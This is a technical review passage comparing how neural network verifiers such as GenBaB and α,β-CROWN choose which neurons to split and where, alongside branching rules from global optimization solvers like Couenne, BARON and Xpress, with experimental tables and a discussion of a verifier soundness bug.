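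Their example is about choosing a neuron, but choosing a point has the same problem, as splitting tanh on [−1, 3] at 1 showed earlier. A table can't account for the worst input, because that input depends on the rest of the network and changes from one subproblem to the next.

**The verifier adjusts the lines later.** The table assumes fixed lines, but when the verifier moves a point of contact during the search, it can remove an error that the table counted. Consider

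h(x) = 0.25x − tanh(x), with x between 0 and 4.

The coefficient of tanh is negative, so the bound uses the upper line. The least-area upper line is the tangent at 2, which gives a verified bound of −0.82, compared with the true minimum of −0.54. Cutting at about 1.28 gives the smallest gap area, reducing it from 1.86 to 0.34. With least-area lines and the split constraint, the worse of the two parts has a bound of −0.68.

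But the verifier doesn't need to split. If it moves the tangent's point of contact from 2 to about 1.32, the slope becomes 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound equals the true minimum. Adjusting this one line therefore improves the bound more than a split that removes over 80% of the gap area.

Adjusting the lower line on this interval, however, can't improve it, because it is the chord and every other valid lower line lies below it. Only a shorter interval can reduce the chord's error, yet the table weights that error the same as the tangent's. A better criterion might give the tangent's error less weight, but adjusting the lines usually won't remove that error completely in a large network, because many neurons share the same worst inputs.

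Shi and colleagues note the same problem with planes for products, where the planes with the smallest volume are optimal for the product itself but not necessarily for the bound on the whole network. Their verifier therefore adjusts the planes, but it doesn't adjust the branching point in this way.

These objections show that the table could be improved. It still verified at least as many properties as the simpler midpoint rule on all twelve networks where Shi and colleagues compared the two using the BBPS score.

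### Current defaults in α,β-CROWN

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* documents an interface to it in the 2026 release of MATLAB. The default settings for branching on general nonlinear operations are close to the published method:

- The score is "shortcut", which corresponds to BBPS. The alternative is "babsr-like", which MathWorks describes as fast but less accurate.
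- Each split produces two parts.
- An optional filter, similar to the one for ReLU neurons, is off.

For ReLU neurons, the verifier uses "kfsb" by default, a variant of filtered smart branching that considers three candidates. A general setting determines how to combine the scores of the two sides of a split. Its default is to take the smaller score, which agrees with the aim in the GenBaB draft. The verifier still adjusts its lines during branch-and-bound by default, so the objection about fixed lines applies to it.

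None of the documented options sets the branching point, so we can't tell from them whether α,β-CROWN now splits smooth neurons at the point from the table or at the midpoint by default.

A recent tutorial does give a definite point, but for a different kind of split. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to verify controllers for physical systems. Such systems often have only a few inputs, so the tutorial cuts the input box, always at the midpoint of one side. The "naive" method chooses the longest side. The "smart" method chooses the input i with the largest value of

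|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where aᵢ is that input's coefficient in the final linear bound. An input with a coefficient of 3 and a range of 0.5 scores 1.5, so it comes before one with a coefficient of 0.5 and a range of 2, which scores 1. The tutorial says that the smart method is often preferable but does not always help. In MATLAB, input splitting is off unless the user selects it, so the tutorial's midpoint rule says nothing about the default for neurons.

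Davis and colleagues have also added lookahead branching to α,β-CROWN in their experiments, but it isn't among the branching methods that MathWorks lists.

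## How much do the choice of neuron and the choice of point each contribute?

Shi and colleagues measure how much each part of GenBaB helps by starting with a verifier that never splits and adding one component at a time. Across twelve networks, the verifier with their neuron score (BBPS) verifies 170 more properties than with the BaBSR baseline, and their table of branching points adds another 27. GELU networks are the only ones where the table adds more than the score.

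### The set-up

The twelve networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Four use sigmoid, two tanh, three sine and three GELU. A label such as 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons each.

Shi and colleagues trained the networks against an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most helps fool the network. In both training and verification, each pixel may change by at most 1/255. They say that without this kind of training, verification would only be possible for much smaller changes.

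They chose the test images separately for each network:

1. Remove every image that bound propagation can verify with fixed relaxation lines.
2. Remove every image for which PGD finds a counterexample.
3. Keep the first 100 of the remaining images.

Every property in the test is therefore fairly hard, and none is known to be false. A count of 58 doesn't mean the network is robust on 58% of all photographs. Some of the other 42 properties may be impossible to prove because they have counterexamples that PGD missed.

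The verifier had 300 seconds per property on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The table shows how many of the 100 properties each version verified. The version without splitting still adjusts its relaxation lines, so it can verify some images that it could not verify with fixed lines.

| Network | No splitting | BaBSR baseline, midpoint | BBPS, midpoint | BBPS, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
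| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

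The 2025 conference paper and the longer version with appendices give the same counts.

### What each component added

Adding up the gains for each activation makes the pattern clearer:

| Activation | Splitting with the baseline | Replacing BaBSR with BBPS | Replacing the midpoint with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (4 networks) | +12 | +55 | +3 |
| Tanh (2 networks) | +11 | +16 | +1 |
| Sine (3 networks) | +14 | +87 | +6 |
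| GELU (3 networks) | +53 | +12 | +17 |

For sigmoid and tanh, nearly all of the improvement over the baseline comes from the neuron score, BBPS. On the 4×100 sigmoid network, the full method verifies 24 more properties than the baseline, and BBPS accounts for 23 of them. The score matters even more for sine. On the 4×100 sine network, splitting barely helps with the baseline score, but with BBPS the number of verified properties rises from 9 to 56.

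On GELU networks the baseline already does well, probably because GELU is similar to ReLU, so a better score has less room to improve the results. The branching point matters more, as expected from the gap areas, where the midpoint was a poor cut for GELU on [−1, 5] but close to the best for tanh on [−1, 3].

The sine result fits this explanation less well. On [−2, 3], the table's point leaves 37% less area than the midpoint, yet using the table adds only six proofs across three networks. The intervals in these networks may be short, which would make the midpoint close to optimal for any activation. Shi and colleagues don't report the interval widths, so this is a guess.

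Splitting at the table's points verifies more properties than splitting at the midpoint on ten networks and the same number on two. That is unlikely to be pure luck, but the difference is a single property on six of the ten, and Shi and colleagues report only one run of each version.

However, these counts may not reflect savings in time, since a proof that takes 20 seconds counts the same as one that takes 290. Shi and colleagues also plot the number of verified properties against time. The version without splitting soon stops verifying more properties, while GenBaB continues. They avoid comparing average times because a stronger verifier also solves harder properties, which raises its average. Comparing the number of subproblems on properties that every version can verify would avoid this problem, but they don't report those numbers.

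### Why the two gains are hard to separate

The experiment leaves out one combination, the BaBSR baseline with the table. The 27 extra proofs therefore show only what the table adds to BBPS, and the table might add more or less to a weaker score.

The table also affects the choice of neuron. BBPS scores a neuron together with its branching point, so a different point can change the ranking. Some of the 27 proofs may come from splitting different neurons rather than from splitting the same neurons at better points. To separate the two effects, one could rank the neurons using midpoints and then split the chosen neuron at the point from the table.

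The missing combination, BaBSR with the table, matters most for the 4×500 GELU network. There BBPS with midpoints verified 36 properties, three fewer than the BaBSR baseline, and adding the table only brought the count back to 39. If the table also helps BaBSR, that combination would have beaten the full method on this network. The three-property difference is small, and Shi and colleagues don't explain it, but it continues a trend. As the layers get wider, the gain from BBPS falls from 10 to 5 to −3 on GELU networks and from 47 to 26 to 14 on sine networks. The verifier can make fewer splits before time runs out in a wider network because each bound takes longer to compute, but this doesn't explain why BBPS would do worse than BaBSR.

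### Digit networks, where splitting helps less

Shi and colleagues also tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks from earlier work that recognise MNIST handwritten digits. They used the first 100 test images without removing the easy ones. The last column shows the number of images for which PGD found no counterexample, so no correct verifier can verify more than that.

| Network | ε | No splitting | GenBaB | VeriNet | Wu and colleagues | Upper limit |
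|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 71 | 65 | 65 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 75 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 62 | 56 | 96 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 84 | 92 | – | 63 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 65 | 65 | 31 | – | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 30 | – | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 16 | – | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 69 | 75 | – | – | 98 |

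Splitting adds 32 proofs in total, but none on the 9×100 sigmoid and 6×100 tanh networks. Shi and colleagues say that the initial bounds on the remaining images are typically too loose for these two networks, possibly because they weren't trained to be robust. That would make sense, because if the initial bound is far below zero, 300 seconds may not be enough even with good choices of neuron and point.

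A larger perturbation also loosens the initial bounds. In the appendix, Shi and colleagues test 4×100 CIFAR-10 networks with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Splitting raises the number of verified instances from 16 to 37 for sigmoid, from 11 to 19 for tanh and from 2 to 22 for sine, but only from 34 to 35 for GELU. At 2/255, it raises the number for GELU from 39 to 65. These tests compare the full method with no splitting, so they can't show whether the score or the table contributed more.

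The comparison with VeriNet is weak evidence about its branching rules. VeriNet needs a commercial solver, and Shi and colleagues could not get a licence for larger problems, so they ran it only on the six smaller digit networks and none of the CIFAR-10 networks. Even on those six, the two verifiers differ in how they compute bounds as well as how they branch. PRIMA, which never splits, verified 61, 68 and 52 images on the three fully connected tanh networks, far more than VeriNet, so VeriNet's low counts there are probably due more to its bounds than to where it splits.

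### Tests on networks with ReLU

A ReLU network gives a cleaner test of the neuron score, because the verifier always cuts at zero. Shi and colleagues compared the scores on one convolutional ReLU network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Method | Verified |
|---|---|
| PRIMA, no splitting | 44.6% |
| Backup score only | 45.0% |
| BaBSR | 45.6% |
| BBPS | 46.0% |
| BaBSR or BBPS, with the backup score | 46.2% |

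BBPS verifies four more photographs than BaBSR. Shi and colleagues think the backup score, which ranks neurons by the intercept of the upper line, largely determines the combined results and obscures the advantage of BBPS. But on its own, the backup score does worse than either BBPS or BaBSR. Alternatively, both combinations may verify nearly everything the verifier can prove in the available time.

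The test also leaves little room for the versions to differ. PRIMA verifies 446 photographs without any splitting, and the best versions verify 462. If Shi and colleagues had removed the easy photographs, as they did for the smooth networks, the gap between the scores might look larger.

Some of the other tested models contain both ReLUs and smooth operations, so the verifier can split only the ReLUs or split everything. The table compares these options for four vision transformers and a benchmark from electrical engineering. For ReLU-only splitting, it includes filtered smart branching, which computes actual bounds for a shortlist of neurons.

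| Model | No splitting | ReLU only, filtered smart branching | ReLU only, BBPS | All operations, GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

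(A head is one of several attention calculations that a transformer layer makes in parallel.)

Splitting raises the total number of proofs for the four transformers from 22 to 242. Splitting only the ReLUs already gives 235, so also splitting the products, divisions and exponentials adds just seven.

In the power-flow benchmark, a network receives the demand for electricity and proposes how to run the power plants. The verifier has to prove that the plan respects physical constraints, such as the balance of supply and demand, which involve sines, products and squares. PGD finds a counterexample to one of the benchmark's 23 properties, and GenBaB proves the other 22. With splits only at ReLUs, BBPS proves 21 and filtered smart branching proves 18, so the choice of neuron accounts for three of the four proofs that GenBaB adds over filtered smart branching. This problem is more practical than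 changing pixels, but 23 properties are a small sample.

LSTMs have no ReLUs, and splitting helps them only modestly. The number of verified properties rises from 82 to 84 on a digit LSTM with an upper limit of 98, and from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 on two CIFAR-10 LSTMs with 100 properties each. The gain is much larger, from 24 to 74, on a residual network with GELU activations and a perturbation of 2/255. These results also don't separate the effect of the score from that of the table.

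### A result above the upper limit

On the 9×100 sigmoid network, Wu and colleagues report 96 verified images, but the PGD attack leaves at most 92 that could be robust. If both groups used the same network, images and perturbation, at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong, because PGD found inputs that break the property for those images. Shi and colleagues conclude that the result of 96 is probably not fully valid.

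The two groups' PRIMA results come from different runs. Wu and colleagues ran PRIMA themselves, with 16 processor threads and a limit of 30 minutes per image, and verified 65 images on the 6×200 network. Shi and colleagues took their figure of 73 from PRIMA's original paper. But both groups say they used PRIMA's benchmark, and a longer time limit can't make a false property true.

This network accounted for 39 of the 69 additional proofs that Wu and colleagues got from refinement. On the other three networks, refinement raised the count only from 173 to 203 out of 297. The counts on these three networks are all well below their upper limits, but they could still include false proofs, because an attack exposes a false proof only when it finds a counterexample for that image.

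Shi and colleagues add that *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper on testing verifiers, also reports the problem. Zhou, Shen and colleagues train 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Any verifier that reports a property as proved when it has a planted counterexample must have a bug. The 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues built on, reported all ten false properties of one tanh network as proved. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version reported none of them as proved. These findings make an error in the earlier result more plausible, but they don't show that the same fault produced the 96.

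α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting made no false claims about the 29 planted counterexamples in sigmoid and tanh networks. It didn't find any of them either, so it left all 29 properties undecided after 100 seconds. A verifier that always ran out of time would also pass this test. On two ReLU networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN did claim false proofs. Zhou and colleagues traced them to a bug in auto_LiRPA, which its developers have since fixed. The bug affects only average pooling layers, which fully connected networks don't have.

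### What remains untested

All of the evidence that separates the effect of the score from the effect of the branching point comes from one team. Shi and colleagues designed GenBaB, trained the CIFAR-10 networks and wrote the version of BaBSR used as the baseline. *SoundnessBench* shares three authors with the GenBaB paper, so it isn't an independent check.

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication and no later comparison of branching points on smooth networks. Most recent work on choosing splits is still about ReLU networks. *Learning to Split* and Davis et al. both describe the problem as choosing among unstable ReLUs.

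The annual verification competition compares whole verifiers, which differ in their bounds, hardware use and attacks as well as their splits, so even a clear win on a sigmoid benchmark would not show which branching choice was responsible. The competition includes a version of *SoundnessBench*, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) list ReLU as that benchmark's only activation.

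The networks in the main experiment are small, with at most 2,000 hidden neurons, and the component-by-component comparison uses only one perturbation size. Most of the gains from BBPS shrink as the layers get wider, so it's unclear whether BBPS would still have a useful advantage on much larger networks.

Shi and colleagues compared their table of branching points only with the midpoint, not with zero, the inflection point or VeriNet's rule. This matters most for GELU, where the table helped most. For GELU, zero is close to the best cut on wide intervals that cross it. Cutting those intervals at zero and all others at the midpoint might give most of the table's 17 extra proofs without a table.

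## What do these rules take from spatial branch-and-bound?

Cutting an interval to tighten a relaxation is much older than neural network verification. Global optimization solvers look for the lowest value of a function over a region and prove that no lower value exists. In 1969, James Falk and Richard Soland published one of the first branch-and-bound methods for such problems with continuous variables. Garth McCormick showed in 1976 how to relax a complicated formula by breaking it into simple operations and bounding each one. Spatial branch-and-bound combines these ideas by splitting the range of a continuous variable and relaxing the problem again on each part.

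Belotti, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP*, describe how Couenne does this. Couenne gives the result of every operation its own variable, so in a neural network a neuron's output would be a variable y with the constraint y = σ(z). The solver then works roughly as follows:

1. Replace each such constraint with straight lines above and below the curve.
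2. Solve the resulting linear program, which means finding the lowest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This gives a lower bound and a value for every variable.
3. If a neuron's values, z̄ and ȳ, are not on the curve, try to exclude that false point with another tangent.
4. If extra lines don't help enough, choose a variable and a branching point, and split.

Step 3 can avoid some splits. Where tanh is concave, a tangent can remove any false point above the curve. No valid line can remove a false point between the curve and the chord below it, because the chord is already the best lower line, so removing that point requires a split. GenBaB's verifier also adjusts its lines before it splits.

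### How solvers choose the variable

The simplest score measures how far the false point is from the curve. For a function of one variable, it is

violation = |ȳ − σ(z̄)| / (1 + |σ′(z̄)|).

For tanh on [−1, 5], the lower line is the chord, which equals 0.71 at z = 4, while tanh(4) is 0.999. If the linear program returns z̄ = 4 and ȳ = 0.71, the violation is 0.29.

Dividing the violation by the slope stops steep functions from dominating the ranking. Belotti and colleagues give the example of eˣ on an interval of width 0.001 starting at 20. The chord can be about 60 above the curve there, although splitting such a short interval would hardly help. Dividing by the slope, which is about 485 million, reduces the violation to about one ten-millionth.

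If a variable feeds several operations, Couenne combines their violations:

score = 0.1 × sum + 1.3 × largest + 0.8 × smallest.

Violations of 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.37. Like ranking neurons by the width of their relaxation, this score ignores how much each error affects the bound. Belotti and colleagues say the score is hardly correlated with the improvement a split would bring.

Violation transfer takes the effect on the bound into account. Mohit Tawarmalani and Nikolaos Sahinidis developed it, and the commercial solver BARON uses it. It measures the error along the input axis. In the example, tanh has the value 0.71 at z = 0.89, so the input would have to move from 4 to 0.89 to explain the false output. The score is

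score = v · Σ|πⱼaⱼ|, summed over the linear constraints j.

Here v is the width of the smallest interval that contains z̄ and, for each operation that takes z as input, a value of z that would produce that operation's current output. The coefficient of z in constraint j is aⱼ, and πⱼ is the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the bound would rise if the constraint became tighter. In the example v is 3.11, so if the sum is 0.1, the score is 0.31.

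The absolute values are necessary because the signed products cancel at the linear program's solution for any variable strictly between its limits, unless that variable is itself the objective. Without the absolute values, most of the interesting candidates would score zero.

VeriNet's score also combines the size of an error with its effect on the output, but it measures the error vertically, as the distance between the two lines. Measuring the error along the input axis can give very different rankings for S-shaped activations. In the flat tail of tanh, a vertical error of 0.29 became a horizontal error of 3.11.

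Strong branching avoids these substitutes for the bound. The solver tries a split of each candidate variable, solves the linear program for both parts, and records how much the bound rises in each. Couenne's score is

score = 0.15 × larger gain + 0.85 × smaller gain.

A split that gains 0.9 on one side and nothing on the other scores 0.135, while one that gains 0.4 on both sides scores 0.4. BaBSR also ranks the second split higher, but gives the larger gain no weight.

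Pseudocosts reduce the work by learning from earlier splits. For each variable, the solver keeps the average gain per unit of change, separately for the left and right parts:

ψ = average of (gain / δ) over past splits of this variable.

It predicts the gain from a new split by multiplying ψ by the new δ. A common combination, reliability branching, uses strong branching until a variable has enough history, then switches to pseudocosts.

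For an integer variable, δ is the distance to the next whole number. A continuous variable has no equally obvious distance, so Belotti and colleagues tested several. One of the better choices was how much shorter each part is than the original interval [l, u], which is u − p for the left part and p − l for the right. Suppose splitting [0, 4] at 1 gained 0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. The left part is shorter by 3 and the right by 1, so ψ, the gain per unit of δ, is 0.2 on both sides. For a later split of [0, 2] at 0.5, the predicted gains are then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on the left and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on the right.

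This prediction would be too high for a smooth neuron that the verifier splits repeatedly. On short intervals, the relaxation error shrinks with the square of the width. If the bound improves in proportion, the second halving of an interval gains a quarter as much as the first, but the pseudocost estimate is half as much.

Belotti and colleagues compared these scores with a limit of two hours per problem. Strong branching built the smallest search tree, or one within 10% of it, on 17 of 33 problems that at least two versions solved, but it was among the fastest on only one. The simple violation score was among the fastest on 14 and violation transfer on 13. Strong and reliability branching did better on the harder problems with integer variables, but the simpler scores did slightly better on hard continuous problems, which are closer to neural networks. Bunel and colleagues made the same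 tradeoff when they accepted more splits in exchange for a score that is quick to compute.

How a solver evaluates a trial split also matters. Belotti, Berthold and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MINLPs to global optimality with FICO® Xpress Global*, describe a commercial solver that uses strong branching near the top of the tree and mainly pseudocosts deeper down. For each trial split, Xpress first tightens the ranges of other variables and adds new relaxation lines. In tests on three versions each of 1,308 problems, it solved 3,036 of the 3,924 instances. It solved 583 fewer without the new lines in the trial splits, and 96 fewer without the tightened ranges. Neural networks may behave differently, but this supports GenBaB's decision to redraw the split neuron's lines for every score, even though GenBaB leaves the other neurons' intervals unchanged.

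### How solvers choose the point

An interval can be cut at its midpoint m or at z̄, the value in the relaxation's solution. Bisection uses m, which minimizes the number of cuts needed in the worst case to make every interval short. Cutting at z̄ excludes the false point from both parts, because Couenne's relaxation is exact at the ends of an interval. However, if z̄ is close to l or u, one part is nearly the same as the parent.

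Solvers therefore usually mix the two points and keep the result away from the ends:

p = max{ l + βw, min{ u − βw, αz̄ + (1 − α)m } },

where w is the width of the interval, α is the weight on the relaxation's solution, and β is the fraction of the interval excluded at each end.

In *On branching-point selection for trilinear monomials in spatial branch-and-bound*, Speakman and Lee (2017) list the defaults of four solvers at the time. They got the values for BARON and ANTIGONE from the developers, and those for SCIP and Couenne from papers and source code. The last two columns apply the formula to the interval [−1, 5], whose midpoint is 2.

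| Solver | α | β | Cut if z̄ = −0.8 | Cut if z̄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| ANTIGONE | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 3.50 |
| BARON | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.40 |
| Couenne | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.50 |

SCIP, for example, would cut at 4, but the upper limit is 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8. The limits don't affect the other three solvers, because the weight on the midpoint already keeps their cuts far enough from the ends. For tanh, GenBaB's table gives about 1.2 in both cases.

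The formula simplifies what BARON does. Speakman and Lee note that the function type, the best solution found so far and other factors can override it. AIMMS's *Point selection strategy*, a manual page for BARON's options, lists a "dynamic" strategy as the default. The alternatives are bisection, "omega" branching (which usually means splitting at the relaxation's solution) and a mix of the two.

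The exact mix of the midpoint and the relaxation's solution seems to matter little. Xpress normally puts 25% of the weight on the relaxation's solution, but changes this for some operations. When Belotti and colleagues used one fixed weight for all operations in Xpress, weights from 0% to 75% lost 19 to 25 of the 3,036 solved cases. The midpoint rule, which is the 0% weight and needs no relaxation solution, therefore lost less than 1% of the cases. Cutting at the relaxation's solution alone lost 145, and took 14% longer on the cases that both versions solved.

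Xpress also has special rules for some functions. The preferred cut for x³ is at zero, its inflection point, because one part is then concave and the other convex. For sine and cosine, Xpress rounds the cut to a multiple of π/2. Switching off this kind of rounding made the affected cases take about 4% longer, but the solver completed three more of them. The benefit is small, and some of it comes from cuts at zero that are unrelated to inflection points.

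Couenne can instead choose the point that leaves the smallest area, as GenBaB does. Its relaxation is different, though, because it can use many tangents. On a stretch where the curve bends only one way, the tangents follow it closely, so nearly all of the remaining area is between the curve and the chord. A cut at p removes a triangle whose corners are the two ends of the curve and the point on the curve at p. The base of this triangle is the old chord, so the triangle is largest where the curve is farthest from the chord. There the curve is parallel to it:

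σ′(p) = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l).

For tanh on [0, 4], this gives p = 1.32. The best point with GenBaB's single tangent is about 1.28, so the two relaxations give nearly the same split point.

In the Couenne tests, however, choosing points by area did not affect performance, even when Belotti and colleagues looked at each type of operation separately. They concluded that shrinking the relaxation is less important than improving the bound, and recommended always considering the relaxation's solution when choosing the branching point. They summarize these tests without giving the numbers.

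This counts against the gap area as a criterion, but it doesn't contradict GenBaB's results. GenBaB's table gave a clear benefit mainly on GELU networks, and Couenne's operations did not include GELU.

### Volume for products of three variables

For operations with several inputs, the area becomes a volume. Speakman and Lee work out the best cut by this measure for a product x₁x₂x₃ of nonnegative variables. The graph of this product lies in four dimensions, three for the inputs and one for the result. They relax it to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the graph, and look for the cut that minimizes the total volume of the two new hulls.

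If all three variables range from 0 to 1, the hull has a volume of 5/24. Cutting x₁ at c leaves a volume of 5c²/24 on the left and (1 − c)(5 − c)/24 on the right, which add up to

(5 − 6c + 6c²)/24.

This is smallest at c = 1/2, where the total is 3.5/24, so the best cut removes 30% of the volume.

With other ranges the calculation is harder. Write [aᵢ, bᵢ] for the range of xᵢ. The proof for a cut of x₁ goes as follows:

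1. Number the variables so that a₁/b₁ ≤ a₂/b₂ ≤ a₃/b₃. The volume formula depends on which variable has the smallest ratio.
2. Add the volumes of the parts [a₁, c] and [c, b₁]. A cut raises the ratio for x₁ in both parts, so x₁ may no longer have the smallest one. On the left this happens when c falls below a₁b₂/a₂, and on the right when c rises above b₁a₂/b₂.
3. The total volume therefore follows up to three different quadratic functions of c, each of which curves upwards.
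4. At every c, the total equals the largest of these three functions. The largest of several convex functions is also convex, so no second, separate minimum can exist.
5. Compare the minima of the three functions and the points where the total switches from one to another.

The best cut is never above the midpoint. For example, with the ranges [1, 35], [2, 12] and [12, 35], the best cut of the first range is at 17.49, and its midpoint is 18. Speakman and Lee prove only a weak lower limit, but in the many cases they checked by computer, the best cut was always at least about 45% of the way along the range. They also show that x₁, the variable with the smallest ratio, is always the best of the three to cut.

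For a function of one variable, the volume in Speakman and Lee's criterion is an area. They note that the best cut depends on how the solver relaxes the function. If the relaxation consists of two straight lines, their criterion is the same as GenBaB's gap area.

They also explain that volume is a sensible measure when every point of the relaxation is equally likely to be the solution, an assumption they consider natural for nonlinear optimization. The assumption fails in linear optimization, where a solution can always be found at a corner. A verifier that uses bound propagation minimizes a linear bound over a box, so the minimum can also be found at a corner. This weakens the case for judging a neuron's branching point by area.

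Counting the errors above and below the graph equally is better justified in a global solver than in a verifier. Speakman and Lee do this because the same product may appear in many places in a complicated problem. In GenBaB, however, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which of the neuron's lines the current bound uses.

### Why GenBaB has no solution to aim at

The linear program in a global solver gives every variable a value, so the solver has a z̄ for each neuron it might split. Bound propagation eliminates those variables, so it finds the worst corner of the input box without giving every intermediate neuron a value.

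A verifier could reconstruct these values by starting from the worst corner and going forwards through the network, placing each neuron on whichever line the bound used. This would give a z̄ and a ȳ for every neuron, but it would require an extra pass for each subproblem.

Even then, the answer may be arbitrary. In the tiny network with two tanh neurons, every input gives the same bound, so z̄ could be anything from −4 to 4. A rule that splits exactly at z̄ might choose a useless point near one end, which is another reason to mix in the midpoint.

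Cutting at z̄ also guarantees less with GenBaB's lines. On a concave stretch, the chord is exact at both ends of each part, so the cut removes a false point below the curve. But the upper line touches the curve at only one point, which may be far from the cut, so a false point just above the curve can remain until the verifier moves that tangent.

GenBaB avoids these complications because its branching point depends only on l and u. The disadvantage is that two subproblems with the same interval are always split at the same point, even if their worst inputs are at opposite ends of it.

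This does not always matter. In the example on [−1, 5], GenBaB's cut at 1.2 raises the lower line at z = 4 from 0.71 to 0.96. The true value there is 0.999, so the cut excludes the false point almost as well as a cut at 4 would.

### What the verification papers credit

The clearest documented link is strong branching, which De Palma and colleagues mention. BaBSR estimates the gains that strong branching would measure, and Shi and colleagues present BBPS as an improvement on BaBSR.

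There is much less evidence of borrowing for the branching point. When Shi and colleagues define the gap area, they credit a 2020 verification paper, also led by Shi, and name no global solver. Couenne had offered almost the same criterion since 2008. The idea may have reached verification indirectly, but the two fields could also have found it independently, since the area between two lines is a natural measure of how tight they are.

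Wu and colleagues add a bound that bends at the neuron's input value in a counterexample, which resembles splitting at the relaxation's solution. In the solvers' formula, this would be α = 1 and β = 0, the setting that did worst in Xpress. The comparison is loose because bending a bound differs from splitting, and the resemblance doesn't show that they took the idea from global optimization.

### Trying several points for each variable

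Ordinary strong branching on a continuous variable fixes the branching point first and then compares variables. Dey, Han and Wang (2025), in *Extreme Strong Branching for QCQPs*, choose both together. Their method is for problems with quadratic functions, and tests several points for every variable:

1. Cut the variable's range at the midpoint and compute the bound on the left part.
2. If that bound is no higher than the best solution value found so far, try a smaller left part. If it is higher, the left part cannot contain a better solution, so discard it and try a cut further right.
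3. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then do the same from the right.
4. Compute any missing bounds, so that every remaining point has a gain for both parts.
5. Choose the variable and point with the largest product of the two gains.

In their example, a variable ranges from 0 to 1. The bound for [0, 0.5] is too low to discard that part, but [0, 0.25] can be discarded. The search then tries 0.375 and 0.3125. Whatever point it finally chooses, it has already shortened the range to [0.25, 1].

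They compared this with strong branching at a preset mix of midpoint and relaxation solution, and with a rule designed for products of two variables. All three rules solved 35 benchmark problems, with these average times:

| Rule | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Strong branching at a preset point | 148.5 s | 24.1 s |
| Rule for products | 57.9 s | 10.3 s |
| Extreme strong branching | 12.3 s | 8.1 s |

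On nine harder problems, the new method left an average gap of 8.8% between the lower bound and the best solution, compared with 48.1% for strong branching at a preset point. Of 20 structural engineering problems, it solved eight within an hour, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved five.

The large improvement over the preset point suggests that the branching point can matter more when a solver evaluates it by the bound instead of by area. But part of the improvement may come from the shortened ranges. Dey and colleagues also focus on problems with at most 100 variables, of a type on which their rule worked especially well.

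A neural network verifier could use the same shortcut. If the part with z ≤ p has a positive bound, the verifier has proved the property there and can raise l to p without creating another subproblem. But it would have to shortlist neurons first, because four rounds from each side can take up to 14 bound computations per variable, or 28,000 for one split in a network with 2,000 neurons.

### Learning which rule to use

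*Learning for Spatial Branching* (Ghaddar, Gómez-Casares and colleagues, 2022) keeps the existing rules for polynomial problems and learns when to use each one. The solver replaces each product with a new variable, such as X₁₂ for x₁x₂, and measures the violation |X₁₂ − x₁x₂|. Six rules combine these violations in different ways. One gives more weight to a variable whose value is far from both ends of its range, and two others use a graph of the problem's structure.

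Ghaddar and colleagues found that no single rule was best on all 354 of their test problems. One of the graph-based rules clearly led on one collection but would have been a poor choice for many problems in another. They therefore trained a model for each rule to predict its performance from features of the problem, and used these predictions to pick a rule before the search starts. They report that the learned choice significantly outperforms the standard rules.

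Choosing the neuron score in this way might help a verifier, since BBPS did slightly worse than the BaBSR baseline on one GELU network. But one small reversal is weak evidence, and training a model would require many more networks.

Berthold and Geis (2026), in *Learning to Choose Branching Rules for Nonconvex MINLPs*, use a model to make a simpler choice in Xpress. Before the first split, they use it to choose between splitting integer variables first and considering integer and continuous variables together. After removing unsuitable cases, such as problems solved without any split, they had 797 runs for training and testing.

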